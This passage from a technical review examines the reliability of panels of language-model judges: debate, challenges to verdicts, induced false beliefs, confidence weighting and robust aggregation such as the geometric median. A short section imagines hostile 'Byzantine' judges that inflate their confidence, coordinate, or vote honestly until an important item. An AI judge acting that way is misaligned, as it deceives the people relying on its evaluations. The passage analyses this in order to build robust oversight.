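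The table gives the percentage of unchanged verdicts, averaged over the pairings and datasets. The last column, from a separate test, shows the average difference, in percentage points, between a meta-judge and the same model judging alone.

| Bias | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds | Meta-judge minus single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 78.1 | 68.7 | 69.0 | +0.1 |
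| Verbosity | 74.1 | 65.7 | 65.9 | −1.1 |
| Bandwagon | 73.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 | −2.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 83.1 | 72.1 | 72.7 | −2.0 |

One round of debate made verdicts less consistent on every measure, by 4 to 11 points, and two more rounds made little further difference. Larger models also became less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, it lost 11 points of position consistency on one dataset and 14 on the other.

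Ma and colleagues interpret these drops as debate amplifying bias, but noise could also cause them. A debate generates much more text than a single verdict, so two debates on the same prompt may well end differently, and the consistency rate counts those differences as bias. The bandwagon test showed the smallest drop, though it should have shown a large one if following the crowd were the main problem. The largest drop came from asking the judge to reason first, which adds no misleading information about either answer. So the results are better evidence that this kind of debate makes verdicts unstable than that it strengthens each bias.

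Position consistency depended heavily on the choice of critic. With the Qwen model as judge on one dataset, it fell from 77.2% to 59.4% after a round with DeepSeek-V3 as critic, but only to 75.4% with Llama 3.3 70B.

Meta-judges did much better, staying within about three points of the single judge on each bias. Those that read two verdicts were about two points less consistent than single judges, while those that read three or four showed no significant difference overall. When a meta-judge read four verdicts and wrote its own, its position consistency was about 2.7 points higher than a single judge's. The comparison isn't quite fair to debate, because the critic was told to disagree and the judges whose verdicts the meta-judge read were not.

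Ma and colleagues also tried a critic without position bias, which they made by applying PINE to an older model, Qwen1.5 32B. PINE changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict in 83.1% of order swaps on one dataset, compared with 64.8% when it debated a copy of itself and 79.3% when it judged alone. Llama 3.3 70B gained less than a point over judging alone on one dataset and lost 3.5 points on the other. A critic that gives the same verdict in both orders would naturally make the judge more consistent, even if that verdict were wrong.

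Adding PINE's verdict to a meta-judge's pool had little effect. Meta-judges chose PINE's verdict as the best less often than they would have by picking at random. PINE's older model may have written weaker explanations, but the result still shows that a meta-judge can't be relied on to recognize an unbiased judge.

### Whether preferences spread between judges

A preference could in principle spread through a panel if one judge influences a second, which then influences a third. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tried to measure this with three agents running on the same DeepSeek model. Each agent could answer in five styles, such as step by step or by citing evidence, and started with a preference among them. The agent wrote two answers in different styles, another agent chose the better one, and the winning style became more likely in the next round.

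After 20 rounds, Liu compared the agent's style weights before and after. With $\mathbf{w}$ as the list of weights, the "contagion coefficient" is

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{before}} \rVert}.$$

This is the relative size of the change and is unrelated to the $\gamma_j$ of Guerra and colleagues. The average for each pair of agents ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

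The main problem is that the formula measures how far the weights moved, not whether they moved towards the evaluator's preference. Random verdicts also move the weights. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the coefficient averaged 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real evaluators. With so few pairs, the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.18$). In a small test with GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coin flips scored slightly higher than the real evaluators (0.169 against 0.149).

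Liu argues that the network as a whole still shows preferences reinforcing one another, because the largest eigenvalue of the table of coefficients exceeds 1. But Liu sets every agent's influence on itself to 1, so the eigenvalue must exceed 1 if all the agents influence one another positively, however weakly. The coin flips also produced a value above 1, about 1.19.

A committee of three evaluators using a majority vote reduced the coefficient by 68.9% on average over four runs. A plausible reason is that voting averages out individual preferences. Liu found the three agents' preferences too similar for diversity to explain the drop. But in the run Liu reports in detail, the coefficient fell from 0.264 to 0.073, which is below the coin-flip average, so the measure can't distinguish a committee with little influence from chance. It's also unclear how a preference would pass from one judge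 to the next, since the rounds change how an agent writes its own answers rather than how it judges others'. The study describes a risk worth testing but gives little evidence that it occurs.

### Challenging a verdict after it is given

A judge can also be shown other people's opinions after it has decided. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, then continued the conversation. They either neutrally asked the judge to reconsider or challenged it by expressing doubt, appealing to authority or arguing for one of the answers.

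Their main measure is the probability that the verdict after the challenge, $z^{(c)}$, differs from the original verdict, $z^{(0)}$:

$$PS = \Pr\left(z^{(c)} \neq z^{(0)}\right).$$

Without a challenge, repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judges to reconsider changed none. When a challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. Appeals to authority changed the most verdicts, at 74%.

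That test can't show whether the judge moved towards the favoured answer or merely abandoned its own, because with two answers these are the same move. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second test in which they chose the favoured answer, $t$, without regard to the judge's verdict. About half of the challenges then supported the judge. They measured steering as

$$DS = \Pr\left(z^{(c)} = t\right) - \Pr\left(z^{(n)} = t\right),$$

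where $z^{(n)}$ is the verdict after neutral reconsideration. Here 19.4% of verdicts changed, but steering was $-0.018$, so the challenges didn't move judges towards the favoured answer overall.

If neutral reconsideration again changed almost nothing, these two numbers imply that the judges reversed about 18% of their verdicts when the challenge opposed them and about 21% when it supported them. The judges seem to have treated any pointed follow-up as a sign of a mistake. The 18% is also far below the 49% in the first test, although both figures are for challenges that opposed the judge's verdict. The choice of favoured answer can't explain that gap, so the two tests probably also differed in some other way.

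Challenges can also correct mistakes. In the first test, judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed. But 68% of the original verdicts agreed, so by the same rule as in debate, accuracy would improve only if judges reversed wrong verdicts at more than twice the rate of right ones. The actual ratio was only 1.2, and 64% of the reversals on pairs with human labels were harmful. Appeals to authority lowered agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%. In the second test, the worst drop was only about 3 points.

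The judges reported at least 70% confidence in every verdict, even those they later reversed. After a reversal, the new explanation overlapped only slightly with the old one, which suggests the judge was justifying a new choice rather than correcting a particular error.

Newer models are also vulnerable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 tasks such as judging whether a text is toxic or written by AI. Trivial edits to the prompt changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. On tasks with yes-or-no verdicts, the most effective fixed challenge, repeated for up to ten turns, changed 25% to 71% of them. Challenges from another model, which adapted its arguments to the conversation, changed 62% to 91%, depending on the task. Where correct labels existed, most changes were away from the correct answer. These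 rates would probably be lower on ordinary items, because the test used items on which judges were likely to be uncertain.

A judge's stability under repetition is a poor guide to how it responds to pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts after trivial changes to the prompt, the fewest of any judge, but 44% under sustained pressure. After a single challenge, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% of its verdicts and GPT-5 changed 32%.

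Disagreement between judges is a more useful warning sign. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the judges' first votes was the best inexpensive predictor of which items would change under pressure. Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern with two judges. Challenges reversed 75% of verdicts when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini initially disagreed, compared with 43% when they agreed, though they disagreed on only 17 pairs. Agreement therefore doesn't guarantee stability, but independent first votes can identify verdicts that need a closer look, even when combining those votes doesn't improve accuracy.

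## Panels whose judges start from a false belief

When most judges share an error before they read anything, disagreement among their first votes can't reveal it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built panels with this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each judge started with a true or a false belief about a topic, read two opposing arguments, and then decided, alone or with others, which side was right.

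The study is part of research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal is to have two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. In this section, "debate" means an argument between two outside debaters, and "deliberation" means the judges' own discussion afterwards.

### How the judges got their beliefs

The material consists of 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific and technical topics. Each topic also has one true and one false general claim. For supersonic aircraft, the false claim is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. In one pair on this topic, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and decided the idea wasn't viable. Anyone who accepts the false general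 claim will probably choose the false statement. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no domain expert checked them.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each made three contributions of up to 100 words without knowing what the judge believed. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading the debate.

Carro and colleagues asked 507 human judges, recruited online, which general claim they already accepted, and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Models are mostly accurate about these claims, so the researchers induced beliefs in them by writing a true or false claim into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before the debate, models chose the specific statement that matched their general claim 87% of the time and people 67%.

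An induced belief is partly an instruction. The prompt told the model to answer from the assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that sticks to the false statement may be obeying the prompt rather than failing to follow the argument.

### People and single models

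The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the debate.

| Judge | No induced belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100.0 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
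| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100.0 | 6.1 → 7.6 |

Each model figure is based on 190 to 198 verdicts, so its standard error is at most about 3 points. The human figures are based on 47 people with a true belief and 45 with a false one, so their standard errors are about 7 points.

Across both groups of people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$ after correction for multiple tests). The debate corrected 19 of 54 wrong verdicts and reversed 4 of 38 right ones. The gain was 16 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 26. The final accuracy is less impressive, since its interval of about 47% to 68% includes the 50% expected from guessing. Another 80 people questioned a single advocate instead of reading a debate. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

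Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o partly corrected an induced false belief, while GPT-5.2 became even less accurate. Without an induced belief, every model in the table was far more accurate than people, with or without a debate, although the paper's title could give the impression that people were the better judges.

Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of three small open models. When no belief was induced, debate lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because the model favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side argued first and 27.3% when the correct side argued second. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this order effect.

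### When the majority holds the false belief

Carro and colleagues built panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A one-judge majority started with the true belief in half the panels and with the false belief in the other half. The table shows how often the panels decided correctly. Each figure in the two middle columns is based on about 200 panels.

| Panel and rule | True-belief majority | False-belief majority | All panels | All, before debate |
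|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, majority vote | 95.5 | 12.1 | 53.8 | 50.5 |
| Seven judges, majority vote | 91.9 | 20.7 | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| Three judges, confidence-weighted vote | 95.5 | 15.2 | 55.3 | 52.5 |
| Seven judges, confidence-weighted vote | 81.3 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| Three judges, forced consensus | 81.9 | 8.1 | 44.0 | 50.8 |

The overall figures are close to 50% mainly because, by design, most of the judges in half the panels started from a false belief, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary panel would be right. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any rule (all $p \geq 0.24$ after correction).

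A short calculation shows why voting can't help here. Let $g$ be the probability that a true-belief judge is right and $f$ the probability that a false-belief judge is right. If two of three judges hold the false belief and vote independently, the majority is right with probability

$$g\left[1-(1-f)^2\right]+(1-g)f^2.$$

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracies after the debate were $g = 0.934$ and $f = 0.081$, which gives a prediction of 15%, close to the observed 12.1%. Nearly all of the 15% comes from cases where one of the false-belief judges happens to choose the right statement, so the vote itself doesn't correct the judges' errors.

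The same calculation gives 24% for seven judges, but only because the misled majority is proportionally smaller, at four to three instead of two to one. With nine judges, six of them holding the false belief, the figure falls to 7%. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, since a larger panel with the same share of misled judges is more likely to be wrong.

The best single judge in any of these panels had the true belief and was right 93% of the time, but a user without labels would have struggled to identify it.

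### What deliberation would have to add

Deliberation must change at least one of the wrong verdicts, without changing the right one, to correct a two-to-one error. All the judges have read the same debate, so the misled judges have already rejected any argument that the correct judge repeats from it. The correct judge would need to contribute something new, such as a fact missing from the debate or a flaw the others overlooked. The two-to-one split isn't evidence of which verdict is right, because the researchers chose it.

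In same-model panels, the judges mostly followed that number. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority after the debate changed their verdicts 25.1% of the time during deliberation, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Without the consensus requirement, individual accuracy barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.0%.

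When panels were forced to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% ($p = 0.022$). The drop came from the 188 panels in which most judges started from a true belief, 20 of which lost a correct verdict. But Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and there were about 16 of these in the whole test. Many of the 20 losses could therefore be deadlocks, so fewer panels may have agreed on the false answer than the drop suggests.

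Carro and colleagues also suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive than correct ones. In three-judge panels of one model, true-belief judges in the minority gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while false-belief judges in the minority adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. The difference wasn't significant after correction, and they note that the false-belief judges may have been more committed to their instructions.

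Mixing five models gave a better result. Deliberation raised the accuracy of judges in diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% ($p = 0.006$), though half of that gain only recovered accuracy they had lost during the debate. These judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, so it's unclear whether a simple vote would have done as well.

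### Human and mixed juries

Voting improved people's accuracy, but deliberation did not. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and took the majority of the verdicts they had already given. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it ($p = 0.028$). Individual accuracy after the debate was about 59% among the 324 people from whom the groups were drawn. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, so the vote added roughly what Condorcet's theorem predicts.

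In another test, 127 people discussed the question in small online groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the mixed juries, one person deliberated with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements. The human judges' accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after deliberation. With 105 people, neither change was significant. Deliberation lowered the models' accuracy from 98.8% to 88.4% for those with a true belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% for those with a false belief.

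These figures are for individual judges, so they don't measure how well a mixed jury would vote. After deliberation, the two models agreed in only about a third of the juries. In the rest, the person's verdict would have decided a majority vote.

### Weighting votes by confidence

If better-informed judges are more confident, counting their votes more heavily could let a correct minority win. Carro and colleagues took their rule from Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, where three models discuss a question and then vote. The winning answer is

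$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_i w(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=a),$$

where $a_i$ is judge $i$'s answer, $p_i$ its stated confidence, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the judge chose answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ is 1.0 for a confidence of 100%, 0.8 from 90%, 0.5 from 80%, 0.3 for values between 60% and 80%, and 0.1 below that. These steps spread out the scores of models that nearly always report high confidence. In ReConcile's test with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 on 100 questions, the weighted vote scored 79.0% and the plain vote 77.1%.

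For human judges, Carro and colleagues used the raw confidence scores as weights, so one person could outvote two others only by being more confident than both combined. Weighting raised accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72. Confidence was still informative, since people who rated theirs at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

The models' votes were weighted using ReConcile's steps. In seven-judge panels, weighting raised accuracy by 22.2 points when the majority held the false belief and lowered it by 10.6 points when the majority held the true one. At those rates, weighting improves overall accuracy only if more than about 32% of panels have a misled majority. Half of the study's panels did, which made weighting look better than it would in most real panels.

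The gain may also depend on the confidence thresholds at which a judge's weight changes. After the debate, single Claude judges with a true belief reported an average confidence of 82, and those with a false belief reported 80. A judge's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when its confidence goes from 79 to 80, so a tiny difference in confidence can decide the vote.

Judges' confidence mostly tracked the induced belief. Holding correctness constant, they were 10.0 points more confident in verdicts that matched the belief, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct verdicts than in incorrect ones. Judges with a false belief therefore tended to be less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

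Evidence from repeated answers by a single model is also mixed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that weighting 16 answers from GPT-4.1-nano by confidence improved on a majority vote across eight classification tasks. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), replacing a majority vote with confidence weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 and 0.4 points under two training methods and lowered it by 0.8 points under a third. The model trained with the third method used so few distinct confidence values that its weights carried almost no information. Weighting helps when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the same question, which good calibration on average doesn't guarantee.

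A confidently wrong judge can win the vote without persuading any other judge. Under ReConcile's stepped confidence weights, a judge that reports 100% outvotes two judges at 75% by 1.0 to 0.6, and would outvote nine judges at 50%. The rule gives the same weight to a judge that is sincerely overconfident as to one that inflates its score.

Weights based on a track record remove this opening. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, ignore stated confidence and estimate each judge's reliability $\mu_i$ from about 25 labelled items. For a single vote between two answers, the weight is

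$$w_i=\log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i}.$$

A judge that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. With Claude Sonnet 4's accuracies, a true-belief judge would have a weight of 2.6 and a false-belief judge one of −2.4, enough to overturn a two-to-one vote for the wrong answer. But Stan and Napoletano require the unreliability to appear in the labelled items and persist afterwards. A judge that is mistaken about supersonic aircraft but reliable on everything else would keep a high positive weight while voting wrongly on aircraft. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates the weights from unlabelled answers, but like Dawid-Skene, this approach offers little protection when most of the panel shares the mistake.

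### Hostile judges and stronger models

A judge with an induced belief is biased but not adversarial. It reads the debate, can change its mind, and doesn't misreport its confidence to win the vote. A Byzantine judge could claim full confidence every time, coordinate with others, or vote honestly until an important item.

In a plain majority vote, the difference matters little as long as most judges hold the true belief. A false-belief Claude judge already chose the wrong statement 92% of the time. If the judges vote independently, replacing the only false-belief judge in a three-judge panel with one that always votes wrongly would lower the majority's accuracy from 88% to 87%. Replacing one of two false-belief judges would roughly halve it, from 15% to 8%. The gap could be larger under confidence weighting or deliberation, where a hostile judge has more ways to influence the outcome, so the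 study can't show how robust those methods are to an attack.

It is also uncertain whether stronger models would correct a false belief more often. All the model judges date from 2024 or 2025, and every same-model panel used Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards it, so newer models did not consistently do better. How researchers induce the belief may also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on COVID-19 claims with judges of differing prior beliefs, and Carro and colleagues note that its model judges with assigned personas outperformed people. A stronger model might weigh the arguments better, but it might also more faithfully follow an instruction to hold a false belief.

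## Corrupted judges and robust averages

A panel's vote is usually wrong when most of its judges share a false belief, but if only a few judges are wrong, the aggregation rule can limit how far their scores move the result. *ROPOLL*, by Acharya and colleagues, is the most detailed study of such rules for judge panels. Its method, also called ROPOLL, keeps the same judges but replaces the mean of their scores with a robust average, which a minority of extreme scores can't move far.

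### A model of occasional failure

Acharya and colleagues use the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each time judge $i$ scores an answer, a biased coin decides whether it works properly:

$$\hat y_i \sim (1-\alpha_i)\,P_i+\alpha_i\,Q_i.$$

With probability $1-\alpha_i$, judge $i$'s score comes from $P_i$, a distribution centred on the answer's true quality $y^\star$. With probability $\alpha_i$, the judge fails and the score comes from $Q_i$, which can be any distribution. A judge can therefore be sound on one answer and corrupted on the next, as when the parser turns a refusal into a zero. A judge that is always hostile has $\alpha_i=1$.

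If $\mu_i$ is judge $i$'s average score when it fails, the mean of $N$ judges is off by an expected

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i-y^\star).$$

If every judge gives a 1 to a tenth of the answers that deserve a 7, the panel's mean is 0.6 points too low on average.

Acharya and colleagues model a working judge as unbiased, but their own measurements contradict this. On one benchmark, three Claude 4.5 models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the reference on a five-point scale, while several small open models scored it too high by similar amounts. A robust average does not correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

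### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Suppose five judges score an answer from 1 to 10. Four honest judges give 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a corrupted one gives 1. The mean is 5.8 and the median is 7. Because both middle honest scores are 7, the median would stay at 7 whatever score the corrupted judge gave.

A trimmed mean drops the extreme scores and averages the rest. In the table, it drops the highest and lowest of the five judges' scores. The table also shows what happens as more of the judges report 1.

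| Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 6, 7, 8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1, 7, 8 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1 |

With two corrupted judges, the median drops only to the lowest honest score. With three, it becomes the corrupted score, and the mean is closer to the truth. The trimmed mean fails earlier because it removes only one low score. Acharya and colleagues describe another version of the trimmed mean, which discards the scores farthest from the mean. In the first row, it would remove only the 1 and return 7. With either version, the user must decide how many scores to discard, because discarding too few leaves corrupted scores in and discarding too many removes honest ones.

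The breakdown point of the mean is $1/N$, since a single unbounded score can move the result as far as an attacker likes. For the median it is $\lceil N/2\rceil/N$, which means three corrupted judges out of five, or two out of three. A median of three judges therefore tolerates exactly one corrupted judge, fewer than the usual phrase "up to half" suggests.

### The geometric median

Judges often score several attributes at once. Taking the median of each attribute separately gives the coordinate-wise median. The geometric median treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

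$$\hat y_{\text{GM}}=\arg\min_z\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert z-\hat y_i\rVert_2 .$$

With a single attribute, this is the ordinary median. With more, it has no general formula, so Acharya and colleagues compute it with an iteration that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start at the mean of the judges' points.
2. Measure the distance from the current estimate to each judge.
3. Give each judge a weight of one divided by that distance, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
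4. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate.
5. Repeat until the estimate barely moves.

Suppose judge A gives an answer 7 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, B gives 6 and 7, and a corrupted C gives 1 and 1. The estimate starts at the mean, which is 4.67 on both attributes. C is about twice as far from the mean as A or B, so it gets about half the weight of each, and the estimate rises to 5.37. It rises to 5.82 and 6.06 in the next two steps and settles at 6.21, where C has about a ninth of the weight of A or B.

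The midpoint of the honest scores is 6.5 on both attributes. The coordinate-wise median is 6 on both because it takes the lower honest score on each, combining A's doubts about clarity with B's doubts about accuracy. The geometric median is closer to the midpoint in this case. But if A gives 7 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, B gives 7 and 8, and C gives 1 and 7, the coordinate-wise median is exactly the honest midpoint of 7 on both. Its accuracy score is 7 because both honest judges agree on that score. The geometric median puts accuracy at 6.42 because C's low score still pulls it down.

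How far can a minority pull it? Acharya and colleagues use a result from the mathematician Stanislav Minsker. If all but a share $\alpha$ of the judges lie within distance $r$ of the truth, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\;r$$

of it, wherever the rest are. With one corrupted judge in three, the factor is 1.15. With two in five it is 1.34, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half.

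This result requires enough judges to be close to the truth. Acharya and colleagues' main theorem includes the probability that they are, which is too low to be useful for small panels. If judges are independent and each fails 30% of the time, the guaranteed probability that the theorem's bound holds is below 6% for a panel of three. Reaching 95% would take about 150 judges. They acknowledge that the version for correlated judges gives no useful guarantee for a panel of three. The bound also stays the same size as the panel grows, although their ICML abstract describes an error that shrinks with the number of judges.

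They also prove that no rule can eliminate the error from corrupted judges, even with unlimited judges. Suppose honest judges give scores around 6 and corrupted judges give scores around 7. If the corrupted share $\alpha$ is large enough, the same mixture of scores could come from honest judges scoring around 7 and corrupted judges scoring around 6, and no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. The remaining error is at least proportional to $\sigma\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of honest scores.

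### Is the mean's bias unbounded?

Acharya and colleagues motivate *ROPOLL* with the claim that the mean has "unbounded bias" under any contamination, however large the panel. Their proof lets one judge's corrupted score be arbitrarily far from the truth. If all five judges on a panel should give a 7 but the corrupted one reports 507, the mean rises by 100 points.

A real panel can prevent this by rejecting or clipping any score outside the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, one corrupted judge in five can then move the mean by at most 9/5, or 1.8 points. The shift is that large only when the honest score would have been at one end of the scale and the corrupted score is at the other. In the example above, changing a 7 to a 1 lowers the mean by 1.2 points. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of scores is corrupted, the expected bias is at most $\alpha$ times the length of the scale.

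So the literal claim holds only if the parser accepts scores outside the scale. Parsers sometimes do, but the cases in Acharya and colleagues' own data are mild. The lowest score recorded on a benchmark with a scale from 0 to 4 was −1. The other half of the claim holds even when scores are clipped to the scale, since a larger panel with the same share of corrupted judges is still no safer. A bias of 1.8 points is also a serious problem when competing systems differ by half a point.

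### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models, mostly from 2025, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma to the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3. They used three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes;
- HelpSteer 3, where the target is a single number from −4 to 4 for how much better one answer is than another;
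- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 answers that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes, so accuracy there means agreement with GPT-4.

They describe HelpSteer 3 as contributing 2,017 items, but the data they released for this evaluation contain 100.

The researchers formed four panels of three judges from the 13 models, with 21 to 89 billion parameters per panel. They then replaced 10% to 50% of the individual scores at random. Each judge's scores were corrupted independently of the others', so at a rate of 30%, two or more of the three judges are corrupted on 22% of the answers. No majority-based rule can be relied on for those answers.

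The corrupted scores took four forms. The table compares the two rules by RMSE.

| Corrupted judge reports | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| The lowest score on every attribute | Within 0.3 points |
| The mirror image of the true scores | Within 0.3 points |
| Top or bottom score at random on each attribute | About 19% less error (38B panel, HelpSteer 2, 30% rate) |
| Values far outside the scale | Up to about 540 times less error |

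The large gap in the last row is mostly due to scores not being clipped to the 0 to 4 scale. At a 40% rate on HelpSteer 2, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2. The Euclidean distance between two sets of five scores on that scale is at most about 8.9, so any panel that stayed on the scale would have had a smaller error than either rule, even if it gave every answer the same mark.

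The near tie in the first two rows needs an explanation, since the corruption there is severe. Acharya and colleagues suggest that such scores happen to preserve the mean. That can't be right for scores at the bottom of the scale, which can only lower it. A more likely reason is that RMSE penalizes large misses heavily. Take three judges who report the exact truth unless they fail, and who all report the same wrong score when they do. The mean is off by a third of the gap when one judge fails. The median ignores one failure but is off by the whole gap when two fail. If each judge fails with probability $r$, the mean squared errors, in units of the squared gap, are

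$$\text{mean: }\frac{r+2r^2}{3},\qquad \text{median: }3r^2-2r^3 .$$

The median has a lower RMSE than the mean only when $r$ is below one sixth, so at 30% the mean does better. But the median has the lower average absolute error at every rate up to 50%. Which rule looks more robust can therefore depend on whether a user prefers many small errors or a few large ones.

A median handles random extremes more easily because the corrupted judges often disagree. When two of the three fail, they pick opposite ends of the scale on about half the attributes, which leaves the honest score in the middle. This helps explain why the gain is clear here and absent for the first two kinds of corruption, where the failures all err in the same direction. The median would lose this advantage against an attacker who controls two judges, because the attacker would make them agree.

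The simple, coordinate-wise median does about as well as the geometric median in most of these tests. Acharya and colleagues found it competitive on values far outside the scale and close on the first two kinds of corruption. They say it lagged only on the random extremes, but they don't report by how much. The 19% is the geometric median's gain over the mean. On HelpSteer 3, each judge gives a single number, so the two medians are identical. The geometric median therefore has no advantage over the simple median for a panel that gives one overall score, and it may have little for one that scores several attributes.

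### A small panel against a very large judge

Under random extremes at a 30% rate, a panel of small judges with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 on HelpSteer 2, compared with 1.55 for Mistral Large 3, which has 18 times as many parameters. Acharya and colleagues conclude that robust aggregation of small judges is a better use of parameters than one large judge.

But they corrupted Mistral's scores at the same 30% rate. A single judge has no other scores to offset its corrupted ones, so the result mainly shows the value of redundancy. The plain mean of the same three small judges scored about 1.45 and also beat Mistral. Equal failure rates are also hard to justify, since the smallest model in the study most often produced output that failed to parse. Someone choosing between the two systems would want to know how often each fails in practice, and which is more accurate when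 neither fails.

When no judges are corrupted, the geometric median is slightly less accurate than the mean. Its error was 0.9% higher in the median case and 6.4% higher at most. In theory, with three independent, normally distributed errors, the median's typical error is 16% above the mean's. The gap is smaller with real judges because they share much of their error, and neither rule removes the shared part. In tests with one to four judges, the benefit of adding judges also levelled off at three.

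### Harmless noise and natural failures

A robust average is worth its small loss of accuracy only if the judges' errors are biased. To test this, Acharya and colleagues replaced some scores with the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, clipped to the scale. The mean did slightly better than both medians, as expected from statistical theory when errors are centred on the true score.

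All three rules also became more accurate as the share of replaced scores grew, so the "noisy" scores must have been better than the real judges' scores they replaced. The control confirms that the mean is the right rule for harmless noise, but it provides little evidence about which rule best handles the judges' ordinary errors, which were worse than that noise.

The study is most directly useful for its data on failures that arose without being injected. On average, the judges' output failed to parse on 0.6% of HelpSteer 2 answers and 3.4% of HelpSteer 3 items, and it never failed to parse on UltraFeedback. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the failure rate on HelpSteer 3 was 33%.

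These failures have a simpler remedy than a robust average. When the parser finds no score, the system can leave that judge out or query it again. Acharya and colleagues dropped natural failures from their uncorrupted test and overwrote them with artificial corruption in the others. Their results therefore don't show how well any rule handles failures as they occur in practice, and they name testing this as the most important next step.

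Correlated errors can weaken a robust average in the same way they can weaken an ordinary vote. If three judges each fail independently on 10% of answers, two or more fail together on 2.8% of answers. If the same sensitive topic causes all three to refuse, they fail together on the full 10%, and so does their median.

### Paying for quality in an open network

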